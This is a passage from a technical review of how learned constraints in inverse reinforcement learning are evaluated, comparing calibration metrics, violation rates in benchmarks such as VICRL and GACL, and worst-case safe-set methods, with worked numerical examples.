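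It is also unclear which number they scored. The network "returns a probability with which a given trajectory is feasible", but that could be the mean of the Beta distribution or the 30 per cent quantile that the planner uses. If the network predicts a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 for a set of trajectories and 80 per cent of them are feasible, the mean is right but the 30 per cent quantile is too low by 0.05. The 10 per cent quantile, used for 90 per cent confidence, would be too low by 0.17. Scoring a quantile would therefore count intended caution as miscalibration.

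The formula for the ECE is similarly ambiguous. It labels every trajectory with a probability above 0.5 as feasible, then compares the accuracy in each bin with "conf". In the version that Pavlovic presents, which the paper cites, "conf" is the probability of the predicted label. It can't fall below 0.5, so two of the five bins would always be empty. This version can also miss errors, as in the earlier example with ratings of 0.2 and 0.8.

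If "conf" is instead the probability of feasibility, the formula should compare it with the fraction of feasible trajectories, not with accuracy. For example, if 100 trajectories are each rated 0.1 for feasibility and 10 are feasible, the ratings are perfectly calibrated. But the predicted labels are 90 per cent accurate, so the formula as written would give a gap of 0.8. The size of the ECE, and perhaps the ranking of the two methods, depends on which calculation the program performed.

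Small differences in ECE would mean little under any of these readings. With 100 trajectories in each of five bins, a perfectly calibrated learner would still have an ECE of about 0.03, because the observed frequencies vary by chance. Averaging over repeated training runs doesn't remove this error, because ECE counts deviations in both directions as positive.

### Correcting for the even split

The ECE depends on the proportion of infeasible trajectories, which was half of the 500 here, and a planner will rarely face that proportion. Suppose a test set has 500 infeasible and 500 feasible trajectories, and a learner gives a 0.9 probability of being infeasible to 90 of the infeasible ones and 10 of the feasible ones. Of these 100 trajectories, 90 are infeasible, so the learner is calibrated at 0.9. If a planner then evaluates 1,000 trajectories, only 50 of which are infeasible, the learner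 would give the same probability to about 9 of the 50 and about 19 of the other 950. Only 9 of those 28, or 32 per cent, are infeasible.

In general, let π be the share of infeasible cases in the test and π′ their share where the planner works. A probability q that is calibrated in the test should become

q′ = q(π′/π) / [q(π′/π) + (1 − q)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

For a test with an even split, this gives:

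| Probability of being infeasible, calibrated at 50% | Corrected for 20% infeasible | Corrected for 5% | Corrected for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Without the correction, a planner with a threshold of 0.05 would reject every trajectory rated 0.10, even at a site where only 0.6 per cent of trajectories with that rating are infeasible. The error is dangerous when infeasible trajectories are more common than in the test. If 80 per cent of trajectories were infeasible, a rating of 0.04 should become 0.14, but the planner would accept the trajectory because 0.04 is below its threshold.

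The even split can also distort a comparison between two learners. A learner calibrated for a site with 5 per cent infeasible trajectories would give those in the example group a 0.32 probability of being infeasible. In the balanced test, 90 per cent of that group is infeasible, so the learner would show a gap of 0.58 even though it is right about the site. A learner calibrated for an even split would do much better. The published curves don't show whether this affected the comparison with VICRL.

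The correction changes the proportions of feasible and infeasible trajectories but relies on each group otherwise looking the same as in the test. If the feasible trajectories in the test stayed close to the demonstrations and the planner's candidates do not, the learner may rate far more than 2 per cent of the feasible candidates at 0.9, and knowing the right base rate would not fix that.

### Finding the region without knowing the probabilities

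Other recent work compares learned constraints with the ground truth in detail but does not check probabilities. For example, Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate inference than earlier methods, and safer policies as a result.

A follow-up, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), does not evaluate the probabilities. Its method gives each feature of the environment an on–off indicator for whether it is a constraint and a weight for how severe it is, then samples combinations of these values. The share of samples with an indicator switched on would estimate the probability that the feature is a constraint, but the algorithm returns only the most probable combination. In one test, a point moves through a plane with two regions to avoid, which carry penalties of 10 and 100, and Papadimitriou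 and Brown compare the recovered weights with these penalties. Their learner also sees demonstrations that enter the regions, ranked from good to very bad, so the test involves much less guessing about undemonstrated states.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) scores many states away from the demonstrations. Its learner represents the constraint as a function g, which is positive in forbidden states, and infers g with a Gaussian process. This gives a mean and a standard deviation for g at every state. The learner looks for states where g is most uncertain and requests demonstrations with start and end points chosen to make the expert pass near them. The baseline requests demonstrations with random starts and goals.

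They then drew random states and measured the fraction that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe. For a simulated unicycle, tested on 2,500 states for each of three obstacle shapes, the active method scored 0.9996, 1.0 and 0.9956, while the baseline scored 0.9788, 0.9912 and 0.9492. For a quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, tested on 27,000 states, the active method scored 0.9919 and the baseline 0.9423. Most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles.

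These are strong results for finding the forbidden region, but learners with very different probabilities could achieve them. On the third unicycle obstacle, an accuracy of 0.9956 means 11 errors in 2,500 states. A learner could reach that accuracy by assigning 0.6 to the states it classifies as forbidden and 0.4 to all others. Its ECE would be about 0.4, and a planner with a threshold of 0.05 would never move. Another learner could make the same 11 errors with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. Its ECE would be below 0.01, but the planner would treat any forbidden states among the 11 as safe. Accuracy only measures whether each state's probability is on the correct side of one cut-off, and the planner usually uses a different cut-off.

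A Gaussian process implies a probability that each state is forbidden. If g has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 at some state, for instance, that probability is 16 per cent. Qiu and colleagues also draw sample constraints from the process to guide the search, and they set the spread of those samples by hand, with a factor of 0.3 in the unicycle and quadcopter tests. If a factor of 1 corresponds to the posterior's own spread, as in the usual construction, then with a factor of 0.3 only about 0.04 per cent of the samples would forbid this state. That setting may be sensible for choosing new demonstrations, but a tester who took the share of samples that forbid a state as its probability would get a very different answer from the posterior's.

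Zhang and colleagues used a test that does not depend on the scale of the predictions. Their method, CF-KKT, trains a neural network to give each state a constraint score. They tested it on four mazes, each with a 161 by 161 grid of positions. For every method, they labelled as unsafe the 15 per cent of positions with the highest scores. They then measured the overlap with the true unsafe region by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 and 0.379 for two earlier methods, although those methods also received data that could include violations.

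Fixing the percentage makes the comparison fair, because scores from different methods have different scales. It also means that only the order of the scores matters. A learner whose scores run from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same IoU as one whose scores run from 0 to 1 if both rank the positions identically. The percentage also limits the highest possible IoU. If 10 per cent of a maze is unsafe, a perfect ranking has an IoU of only 0.67.

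In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues examined the ranking and the cut-off separately. CF-KKT learns from two signals: optimality conditions based on the KKT conditions, and the generated higher-reward trajectories described earlier. They trained the network on each signal alone and then on both, in five MuJoCo environments. To measure ranking they used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen infeasible state scores higher than a randomly chosen feasible one, so guessing gives 0.5. They also compared the share of transitions that each learned constraint admitted with the share that the true constraint admits:

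| Training signal | Mean AUC | Mean gap between admitted share and true share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated trajectories only | 0.778 | 0.526 |
| Optimality conditions only | 0.564 | 0.232 |
| Both | 0.749 | 0.123 |

The network trained only on generated trajectories ranked transitions best but admitted none, so a planner could not use it despite the useful information in its scores. Zhang and colleagues describe the combined version as better calibrated, which is true in the sense that it admitted about the right number of transitions.

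That is a weaker property than calibration of q(s), because a learner can admit the right number of transitions but choose the wrong ones. One of their simplified versions, trained only to accept the expert's own states, admitted 47.1 per cent of transitions in the hopper environment, close to the true figure of 45.3 per cent, but its AUC was 0.510, barely better than guessing.

### Recalibrating on labelled states

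If a learner ranks states well but its probabilities are wrong, a tester with labelled states can correct them by recalibration. Recalibration fits a function from predicted probability to observed frequency on one set of labelled states, then applies it to new predictions. In the ten-state example from the first section, it would change 0.1 to 0.20, 0.4 to 0.67 and 0.9 to 1.00. A real test would use far more than ten states, and usually a smooth or steadily increasing function. A strictly increasing function leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

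Recalibration can correct an error that demonstrations can't. If the learner rates all states like b at 0.2 and 40 per cent of a labelled sample of them are forbidden, the corrected rating is 0.4. But recalibration uses only the rating, so all states with the same rating get the same correction. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 states rated 0.2. Ninety are near demonstrations, and 18 of those are forbidden. The other ten are like b, and 4 of those are forbidden. Recalibration changes 0.2 to 0.22, which makes the ratings of states near demonstrations slightly less accurate and leaves the ratings of states like b too low by 0.18.

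Reweighting can help if the planner will meet a different mixture of states. Suppose half the states it considers will be like b. The tester gives each calibration state a weight equal to its type's share in the new mixture divided by its share in the calibration set. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for states near demonstrations and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for states like b. The weighted frequency is 0.30, which is right for the new mixture as a whole. The estimate is less precise, however, because the weighted sample is only about as informative as 36 equally weighted states.

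Reweighting works here because the calibration set contains some states like b. If it had only one, that state would have a weight of 50 and its label would determine half of the answer. If it had none, the tester would have nothing to reweight. Reweighting also assumes that states of the same type are forbidden equally often in both places, which the tester can't confirm from the ratings alone.

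### Conformal prediction and shifted conditions

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, without estimating a frequency for each rating. The tester picks a measure of how badly a prediction fits an answer and computes it for each labelled case. With 99 cases and a 90 per cent target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose value is no higher than the cut-off. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of all 100 is equally likely, the value for its true answer is among the 90 smallest with probability at least 0.9, so the set contains the true answer with at least that probability.

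For constraints, the possible answers are "allowed" and "forbidden". The misfit could be one minus the probability the learner gives the answer. With a cut-off of 0.7, a state with q(s) = 0.2 gets a set containing only "allowed", because "forbidden" has a misfit of 0.8. A state with q(s) = 0.4 gets both answers, so a cautious planner would avoid it.

The guarantee can be of little use when forbidden states are rare. If 5 per cent of states are forbidden, answering "allowed" everywhere is correct 95 per cent of the time, which meets a 90 per cent target but misses every forbidden state. A tester can avoid this by calibrating on forbidden states alone. With 99 labelled forbidden states, the planner would refuse any state whose q(s) is at least as high as the tenth-lowest among them. It would then refuse at least 90 per cent of forbidden states on average, provided new forbidden states are exchangeable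 with the labelled ones.

An experiment on robot motion shows how much that condition matters. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, predict where a simulated robot will be after its next move. Their robot crosses maps with normal ground and slippery ground, where each movement is 1.3 times as large as the robot's model expects. The target was for the predicted region to contain the robot's next state 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the range over four maps:

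| Calibration | Uses data from the tested map | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 90% | 6% |
| One cut-off everywhere | yes | 100% | 62–72% |
| Local cut-offs by position, speed and action | yes | 91% | 93–94% |
| Local cut-offs by camera view, speed and action | no | 91% | 91–94% |

The single cut-off failed on slippery ground even though its calibration data came from the same map. Its regions were typically 40 to 53 times as large as necessary on normal ground and too small on slippery ground. If coverage is 100 per cent on normal ground and 70 per cent on slippery ground, the average is still at least 90 per cent as long as no more than a third of the moves are on slippery ground. The overall guarantee can therefore hold even when the regions miss 30 per cent of moves on slippery ground, where errors matter.

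The last row shows Marques and Berenson's own method. It compresses the camera's view of the ground ahead into six numbers, and a decision tree uses these, with the speed and action, to divide the cases into groups with similar errors. The method then uses separate data to set a cut-off for each group. It needs no data from the tested map, but it does need data from similar ground elsewhere. In their example, the robot should have driven over some ice before it can judge icy roads.

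A constraint learner could copy this design by grouping states by how much reward the expert gave up to avoid them, or by their distance from the nearest demonstration. States like a and b would then get separate cut-offs. But the labels are hard to get. A robot's position can be measured after every move, and Marques and Berenson could calibrate on 176,000 to 242,000 simulated moves. Constraint learners get no such feedback about a state that everyone avoids. The demonstrations label every state they visit as "allowed", so a recalibration function fitted to those labels would lower every constraint probability to zero.

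Labels for undemonstrated states have to come from a simulator, an inspection or someone willing to enter those states. Without such labels, a recalibration function still returns a probability, but one estimated from states of some other type. Local conformal prediction needs at least nine labelled cases in a group for a 90 per cent guarantee, and 99 for a 99 per cent guarantee. With fewer, the cut-off becomes infinite and the prediction set contains both "allowed" and "forbidden".

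## The third view: judge the posterior by how often the resulting policy breaks the rules

Labeling states that nobody enters takes a lot of work, but a tester can avoid most of it by checking only the states that the learned policy visits. The tester trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the learned constraint, then runs it in an environment where the true constraint is known. The violation rate is the share of trajectories that break the true constraint. Researchers usually report it together with the feasible reward, which is the reward a policy collects before its first violation.

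This is the usual measure in research on constraint inference, even for methods that output a probability distribution.

### Why researchers count violations

A violation is the harm that users want to prevent. The operator of a delivery robot cares whether it enters a forbidden room, not whether the program gave that room a 0.3 or 0.6 probability of being forbidden. If the planner avoids every room above 0.05, the robot stays out either way, although the two probabilities have different calibration errors. The violation rate also captures errors made after the learner has produced its probabilities, since it rises if the planner handles them badly or the robot slips.

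The measure also works where labelling a representative set of states is infeasible. One standard test uses a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10^34 states, most of them poses the robot could never reach. Running the policy produces the sample of states, and the tester only has to compare one coordinate of each state with a limit.

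Errors in states that no policy enters may also be harmless. State b in the earlier example isn't on any useful route, so a planner for that task ignores it whether its rating is 0.2 or 0.9. But a task with a different destination could put b on the best route. The main experiments that use this measure test the policy on the task the expert demonstrated, so we learn little from them about states like b.

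### Seven environments with one limit each

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, Luo and colleagues built the environments that much of this research uses. Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers respect, so they chose limits themselves, gave them to simulated experts during training, and kept only the trajectories that complied. Five of the environments use the MuJoCo robots from the ECE experiment. The other two are highway scenes reconstructed from recordings of German traffic. One has a speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires a gap of at least 20 m between cars.

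They chose limits that an agent would break to earn more reward if it didn't know them, but could obey if it did. They rejected highway speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s because many of the recorded cars were already going faster at the start. When the required gap was 40 or 60 m, even an agent that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep its distance.

This selection is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it makes the inference easier than it would be elsewhere. When obeying a limit reduces the expert's reward, the expert's absence from the far side is evidence of the limit, as it was for state a. Liu and colleagues write that it is reasonable to infer that places no expert visited are unsafe. That works in environments designed around a limit that reduces reward, but in a warehouse full of corners that nobody needs to visit, we would label much of the floor unsafe by the same reasoning.

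Their own method, VICRL, trains a neural network that outputs a Beta distribution over the feasibility of each state-action pair, rather than of a whole trajectory like the one described earlier. Training raises the feasibility of steps in the demonstrations and lowers that of steps the current policy takes, and the two effects cancel once the policy behaves like the expert. Training also penalizes the network for moving away from a prior distribution.

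To simplify the computation, they sum this penalty only over state–action pairs in the data. That matters for state b, where an exact posterior would equal the prior. If neither the expert nor the policy visits b, no part of the training applies to it directly, so its rating depends on how the network extrapolates from other states. Violation rates can't measure the resulting errors, because the policy doesn't visit b.

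The benchmark compares VICRL with three other methods. One, GACL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the policy's and subtracts reward for steps that look unlike the expert's. GACL has no probability distribution over constraints.

| Environment | True limit | Violation rate, VICRL | Violation rate, GACL | Feasible reward, VICRL | Feasible reward, GACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
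| Half-cheetah | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 0% | 3,810 | 3,480 |
| Ant | x ≥ −3 | 2% | 0% | 13,700 | 7,210 |
| Walker | x ≥ −3 | 7% | 0% | 93 | 28 |
| Biased Pendulum | x ≥ −0.015 | 39% | 100% | 6.6 | 0.85 |
| Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | 59% | 42% | 191 | 578 |
| Highway, speed | ≤ 40 m/s | 24% | 14% | −0.9 | −19 |
| Highway, gap | ≥ 20 m | 31% | 19% | 4.6 | −17 |

GACL matches or beats VICRL on violations in six of the seven environments, but earns less reward in all except the swimmer. On the highway, its cars left the road much more often than those of the other methods. Leaving the road breaks neither the speed limit nor the minimum gap, so it doesn't count as a violation.

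### Linking violations to a stated confidence

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian and colleagues linked the violation rate to the confidence level that the user chooses. They ran their method at 70 per cent confidence in the same seven environments, adding noise to the robots' movements and repeating each experiment 50 times. The violation rate fell below 30 per cent for every robot except Biased Pendulum, which they describe as hard for all methods. They took this to confirm that the learned constraints were at least as strict as the true ones 70 per cent of the time.

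They then raised the confidence to 80 per cent and trained on 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. The violation rate eventually fell below 20 per cent, again except in Biased Pendulum. Rewards rose with the number of demonstrations, as expected if more evidence loosens the constraint.

They also trained the walker on 150 demonstrations at confidence levels of 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Violations and rewards both fell as the confidence level rose, so users can adjust it to trade reward for caution. They report that the violation rates agreed with all four levels.

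Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address two kinds of uncertainty that can cause violations. The first is chance in the environment, which can push a robot over a limit it knows. To reduce this risk, their policy keeps down the average cost of its worst outcomes, not just the average over all outcomes. The second is a lack of data, which can lead the learner to misjudge an unfamiliar state. To reduce that risk, another network generates extra trajectories resembling those of the expert or the current policy, and the learner trains on them too.

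In three grid environments where 1 per cent of moves were random, their method had violation rates of 13, 9 and 34 per cent, compared with 35, 33 and 45 per cent for VICRL. They also tested it on the five robots and the highway speed limit. They measured violation rates and feasible rewards, which don't show whether the method's uncertainty estimates match its errors.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does not use a constraint posterior. Its method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to belong among the demonstrated ones, and assigns lower value to states that seem not to belong. The paper presents this as a way to avoid the "calibration issues" of identifying constraints.

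They recorded 40 human demonstrations, made with a keyboard, for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They measured the total safety cost of an episode instead of the share of episodes with a violation. Each entry below gives the average cost, followed by the average reward:

| Task | No constraint (SAC) | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
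| Circle, with a boundary only | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Goal, among several hazards | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Button | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Push | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 0 / 7.5 |

VICRL did best on the task whose only constraint is a boundary. On the Goal task, where hazards are scattered, its constraint seems not to have reduced the cost. An unconstrained policy trained with PPO, the algorithm VICRL uses to train its policies, had a slightly lower cost, 57.2. On the Button and Push tasks, VICRL had a low cost but failed at the task. The low cost could be due to an accurate constraint, or to a policy too cautious or too badly trained to go near the hazards. With only three training runs per method, the differences between tasks are suggestive at best.

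### How a good score can hide bad probabilities

The benchmark contains evidence that a policy can behave well even when the learned constraint is wrong. Liu and colleagues compared the learned forbidden cells with the real ones on four small grids. VICRL and two other methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but their learned constraints differed considerably from the true ones and in most cases forbade too much. Xu and Liu also found unnecessary constraints in what an earlier method learned on a grid, and fewer with their own method.

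Repeating the training doesn't solve this problem, because the half-cheetah's limit is −3 in every run, even if the initial network weights and random events differ. Suppose a learner always places the limit near −2.5, whatever the demonstrations. It will be strict enough in all 50 runs, but would be too loose in all 50 if the true limit were −2. A probability of 70 per cent should describe how often the learner is strict enough over a range of limits, and neither result measures that. In this sense, each environment provides one draw, and three of the seven share the same limit.

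A single limit also favours a crude rule that forbids every position beyond the most extreme one in the demonstrations. If the experts never go further back than −2.8, the rule forbids everything below −2.8, so a policy that follows it won't cross a limit of −3, apart from the effects of noise. If the true limit is instead −10 and the experts had no reason to go further back, the rule wrongly forbids everything between −2.8 and −10, but its violation rate is still zero. Its reward on the demonstrated task may also barely fall, because the experts' own route is still allowed.

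In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe one such method, which treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe, and warn that it may perform very badly on new tasks. GACL is less extreme, but it also penalizes behaviour that looks unlike the expert's. Xu and Liu found that it had the fewest violations on the highway but judged it too conservative to be of much practical use.

The policy's own choices hide further errors. Take a planner with a threshold of 0.05 and 100 undemonstrated states:

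| Stated q(s) | Number of states | Number forbidden | Does the planner enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 | 0 | yes |
| 0.30 | 40 | 2 | no |
| 0.90 | 20 | 18 | no |

The learner is badly wrong about the middle group, where 5 per cent of the states are forbidden, not the 30 per cent it predicted. Yet the violation rate is zero, and it would still be zero if all 40 of those states were forbidden, or none. This kind of test can catch ratings that are too low, since a forbidden state rated 0.01 on an attractive route soon produces violations, but it doesn't check ratings above the threshold.

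Unnecessary caution can reduce the reward only if the avoided states offer a better route. Even then, a low reward can have other causes. VICRL's reward of −14.1 on the Button task could come from false alarms, poor policy training or both.

Violations can also vary when the constraint stays the same. Xu and Liu gave several training algorithms the true limit for the half-cheetah and ran them in a noisy environment. In most cases, the version that guarded against its worst outcomes broke the limit less often than the version that considered only the average. The difference came from how the algorithms trained the policy.

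Noise may also explain part of the Biased Pendulum result. The cart earns the full reward at −0.01 and beyond, and the limit is −0.015, so the positions that earn full reward without breaking the limit form a strip only 0.005 wide. Subramanian and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every step in every environment. If noise of that size affected the cart's position, a cart in the middle of the strip would cross the limit on about half of its steps, even if the constraint had been learned perfectly. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because VICRL broke the limit in 39 per cent of trajectories in the benchmark's version without noise.

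A learner can do well on this measure without estimating probabilities. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth's *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied ordinary reward learning to the five robots. The program learns a penalty for each state and action, with no distribution over constraints. On average, it matched or outperformed MECL, one of the benchmark's constraint-learning methods, on both violations and reward. The comparison left out VICRL and used a different algorithm from MECL's to train the policies, so it doesn't settle which approach is best.

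Many constraint learners assign each step a cost, such as its probability of being forbidden, and require the policy to keep the expected total below a budget. Halving every cost and the budget leaves the same policies available. A learner whose probabilities are all half as large as they should be can therefore produce the same policy as a calibrated one, if the experimenter adjusts the budget to suit. In a related result, Hugessen and colleagues prove that if the learner can choose any multiple of a penalty, it doesn't need the separate multiplier that constrained methods adjust during training, and the problem reduces to ordinary reward learning.

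### Whether 30 per cent violations means 70 per cent confidence

The violation rate is the share of trajectories that break the true constraint, while the promised confidence level is how often the learned constraint should be at least as strict as the true one. If the policy always obeyed the learned constraint, one that was strict enough would prevent all violations. A valid 70 per cent guarantee would then mean that violations occur under at most 30 per cent of learned constraints. A higher rate would count against the guarantee, but a lower rate wouldn't confirm it.

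Suppose the true limit is −3 but the learned limit is −3.5 in every run. The policy might still go beyond −3 in only 5 per cent of trajectories. Someone who looked only at violations would conclude that the method had easily met its 70 per cent target, although the learned constraint was strict enough in 0 per cent of runs.

The violation rate can also be high when the constraint is correct or slightly too strict. A learned limit of −2.9 is always strict enough, but a robot that tries to stand still there, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 in its position, has a 31 per cent chance of crossing −3 on a single step.

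For the same reason, the experiment with four confidence levels is better evidence about the order of the levels than about their values. A setting of 30 per cent allows violations in up to 70 per cent of cases, so even a poor learner might meet it. A method that ignored the setting and always returned the same very cautious constraint could stay within all four limits. The fall in violations as the confidence rose rules out that explanation, but violations would also fall if the settings of 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent actually delivered 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent.

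### What a one-sided guarantee would need

Someone who only wants safety may not mind this. If a user asks for 70 per cent confidence and the constraint is strict enough 95 per cent of the time, the extra caution causes no violations. The guarantee of "at least 70 per cent" is still true, and many safety standards are one-sided in the same way. A system that runs at one fixed setting therefore doesn't need two-sided calibration.

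A constraint that forbids everything is always strict enough, so the guarantee is only useful together with a measure of how much permitted behaviour the constraint blocks. Subramanian and colleagues aim for the least restrictive constraint that reaches the chosen confidence. A method that delivers 95 per cent when the user asked for 70 falls short of that aim and probably loses reward. A planner that weighs risk against reward would also make poor decisions if it treated the 70 per cent as accurate.

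A learned constraint on the gap between cars is strict enough if it requires at least the true minimum distance. The paper's driving example reverses this guarantee. It describes a learned gap d such that the true safe minimum is at least d, which would permit gaps that are too short.

Neither the violation rates nor the earlier ECE experiment shows how often the guarantee holds. To test this directly, a tester could train the learner using a known constraint and a set of demonstrations, then search for any forbidden behaviour that the learned constraint allows, including behaviour the trained policy avoids. If the search finds none, the learned constraint covers the true one. The tester would repeat this many times with new demonstrations. If the chosen confidence is 70 per cent, at least about 70 per cent of the learned constraints should cover the true one.

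The computing time seems manageable. Liu and colleagues needed two to four hours for one training run on a robot, so 100 repetitions would take 200 to 400 hours of machine time, although Subramanian and colleagues' method is slower. The search is harder than it looks, even for a robot with a single limit, because a learned constraint may depend on the robot's whole pose and speed, and might forbid a position of −3.1 in most poses but allow it in a few. The benchmark paper plots the learned cost against position, but such curves average over the other variables and could hide those exceptions.

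The tester would also have to decide whether the guarantee covers each trajectory separately or all of them together. In the method's formula, the confidence applies to one trajectory at a time, but a constraint that is "at least as constraining" as the true one has to be strict enough for all of them together. If the guarantee held with 90 per cent probability for each of ten independent trajectories, it would hold for all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

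Exact limits cause another problem, because the formula requires a trajectory's true feasibility to be at least as high as the learned value. A trajectory that crosses an exact limit has a true feasibility of 0, but the learned value is a quantile of a Beta distribution, which is always above 0. Every forbidden trajectory therefore fails the requirement, however cautious the learner is. To run the test on this benchmark, the tester would need to choose a value below which a trajectory counts as forbidden, and the policy would need to obey the same cut-off.

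## The fourth view: where the data are silent, use worst-case sets instead of probabilities

Demonstrations can't correct q(b), so a planner that enters states like b because the learner gives them a constraint probability of 0.02 is relying on the prior someone chose. A designer can avoid this dependence by not using probabilities in those states. The planner then enters only states that every constraint consistent with the demonstrations allows. If the real constraint is among the ones considered, the planner never breaks it.

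This protection also holds in every individual environment, whereas a calibrated rating is right only on average. For example, a planner that stays out of the storage room described earlier is safe in every building.

### Safe, unsafe and unsure states

Let F be the set of consistent constraints, meaning those that the expert obeyed and under which the expert had no better option. Two intersections over F define what the learner knows for certain:

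guaranteed-safe set = ⋂ {s : C allows s}, over every C in F

guaranteed-unsafe set = ⋂ {s : C forbids s}, over every C in F

All other states are unsure. The earlier obstacle has its bottom at height 1 and its top somewhere between 2 and 5, so heights from 1 to 2 are guaranteed unsafe, heights above 5 are guaranteed safe, and heights between 2 and 5 are unsure. A planner that uses only the sets avoids every unsure height, even those where q is low.

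Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, check a state by using a solver to look for a constraint that fits the demonstrations but forbids the state. If there is none, the state is guaranteed safe. They then look for one that fits the demonstrations and allows the state, and if there is none, the state is guaranteed unsafe. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, apply the same definitions to experts who are only locally optimal, and show how a planner can keep to the guaranteed-safe states. Their method also works when part of the expert's cost function (the negative of a reward) is unknown. That uncertainty can shrink the two guaranteed sets but never enlarge them, because more constraints then fit the same demonstrations.

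Consistency depends on the model of the expert. Under the maximum-entropy model, even three detours don't rule out that state a is allowed, so a stays classed as unsure although q(a) is 0.993. Set-based methods usually assume instead that the expert's cost is at most 1 + δ times that of the best allowed route. Suppose the expert takes a detour that costs 12 when the short route costs 10. If δ is 0.1, the best allowed route costs at least 12/1.1, or about 10.9, so the short route must be forbidden. If δ is 0.25, the best allowed route could cost as little as 9.6, so the short route may be allowed.

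### How much safe demonstrations can reveal

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, studied what a learner can infer with certainty from safe, optimal behaviour alone. If an optimal expert passed up a trajectory that scores better on its objective, that trajectory must contain a forbidden state.

They proved that if the system moves at most Δx in one time step, every state that can be guaranteed unsafe lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. To single out one forbidden state on a trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration, the learner has to know that all the other states on that trajectory are allowed. The forbidden state is then one step away from an allowed state, so it can't be further than Δx from the edge. In continuous time the steps become infinitely small, so only the edge can be guaranteed unsafe.

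For a forbidden square of 10 m by 10 m and steps of 0.5 m, this outer ring covers 19 per cent of the area. Not knowing about the other 81 per cent does little harm, because a robot that avoids the whole ring can't reach the interior. The bigger problem is that demonstrations often reveal only part of the ring. For example, if the expert minimizes path length, the learner can't identify forbidden states beside a long straight edge, because no shorter path has just one state there.

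Chou and colleagues illustrated the theory on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there were 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remained:

| Demonstrations | Sets consistent with the demonstrations alone | Sets left after using cheaper trajectories too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
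| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ only in whether they forbid one of two cells, the other, or both. No further task would distinguish these sets, because no better path goes through just one of the two cells. The earlier short route with two states had the same ambiguity.

The four demonstrations visited 17 cells, and the learner could prove that six of the other eight were forbidden. This method can never prove that an unvisited cell is allowed, because forbidding one more unvisited cell doesn't conflict with any demonstration or make a better trajectory safe. The status of state b will therefore always be uncertain.

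To certify unvisited states as safe, the learner has to assume something about the shape of the constraint. The 2019 method, like the later one in the quadrotor trials, assumes a union of boxes. If there is a single box and the demonstrations confine it to the area around a, then b is guaranteed safe. But if the learner allows for a second box, of any size, that the demonstrations don't require, a small one could cover b or any other unvisited point, so only the demonstrated states are guaranteed safe.

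Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the learner assumes at least as many boxes as the real constraint needs. They also note that data alone can't establish an upper limit on how many it needs, because the demonstrations may never touch some part of the constraint, so the designer has to supply the limit. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the planner may have no path left that it can use.

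### A safe set when the rewards are unknown

Even state a gives little evidence if the learner doesn't know what the expert wanted, since a driver might take a detour for the view. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, build a safe set without such evidence. They assume several experts who pursue different, unknown rewards but respect the same limits. Each limit caps an average total, such as the time a driver spends too close to other cars, and a cap of zero is a complete ban.

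The method, CoCoRL, describes each step by a list of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. For each expert, it adds up the features along each trajectory, giving later steps less weight, and averages the totals. Each expert becomes a point with one coordinate per feature. The safe set is the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. CoCoRL then converts the sides of the hull into linear inequalities and searches for the policy that satisfies them and has the highest return under a new reward.

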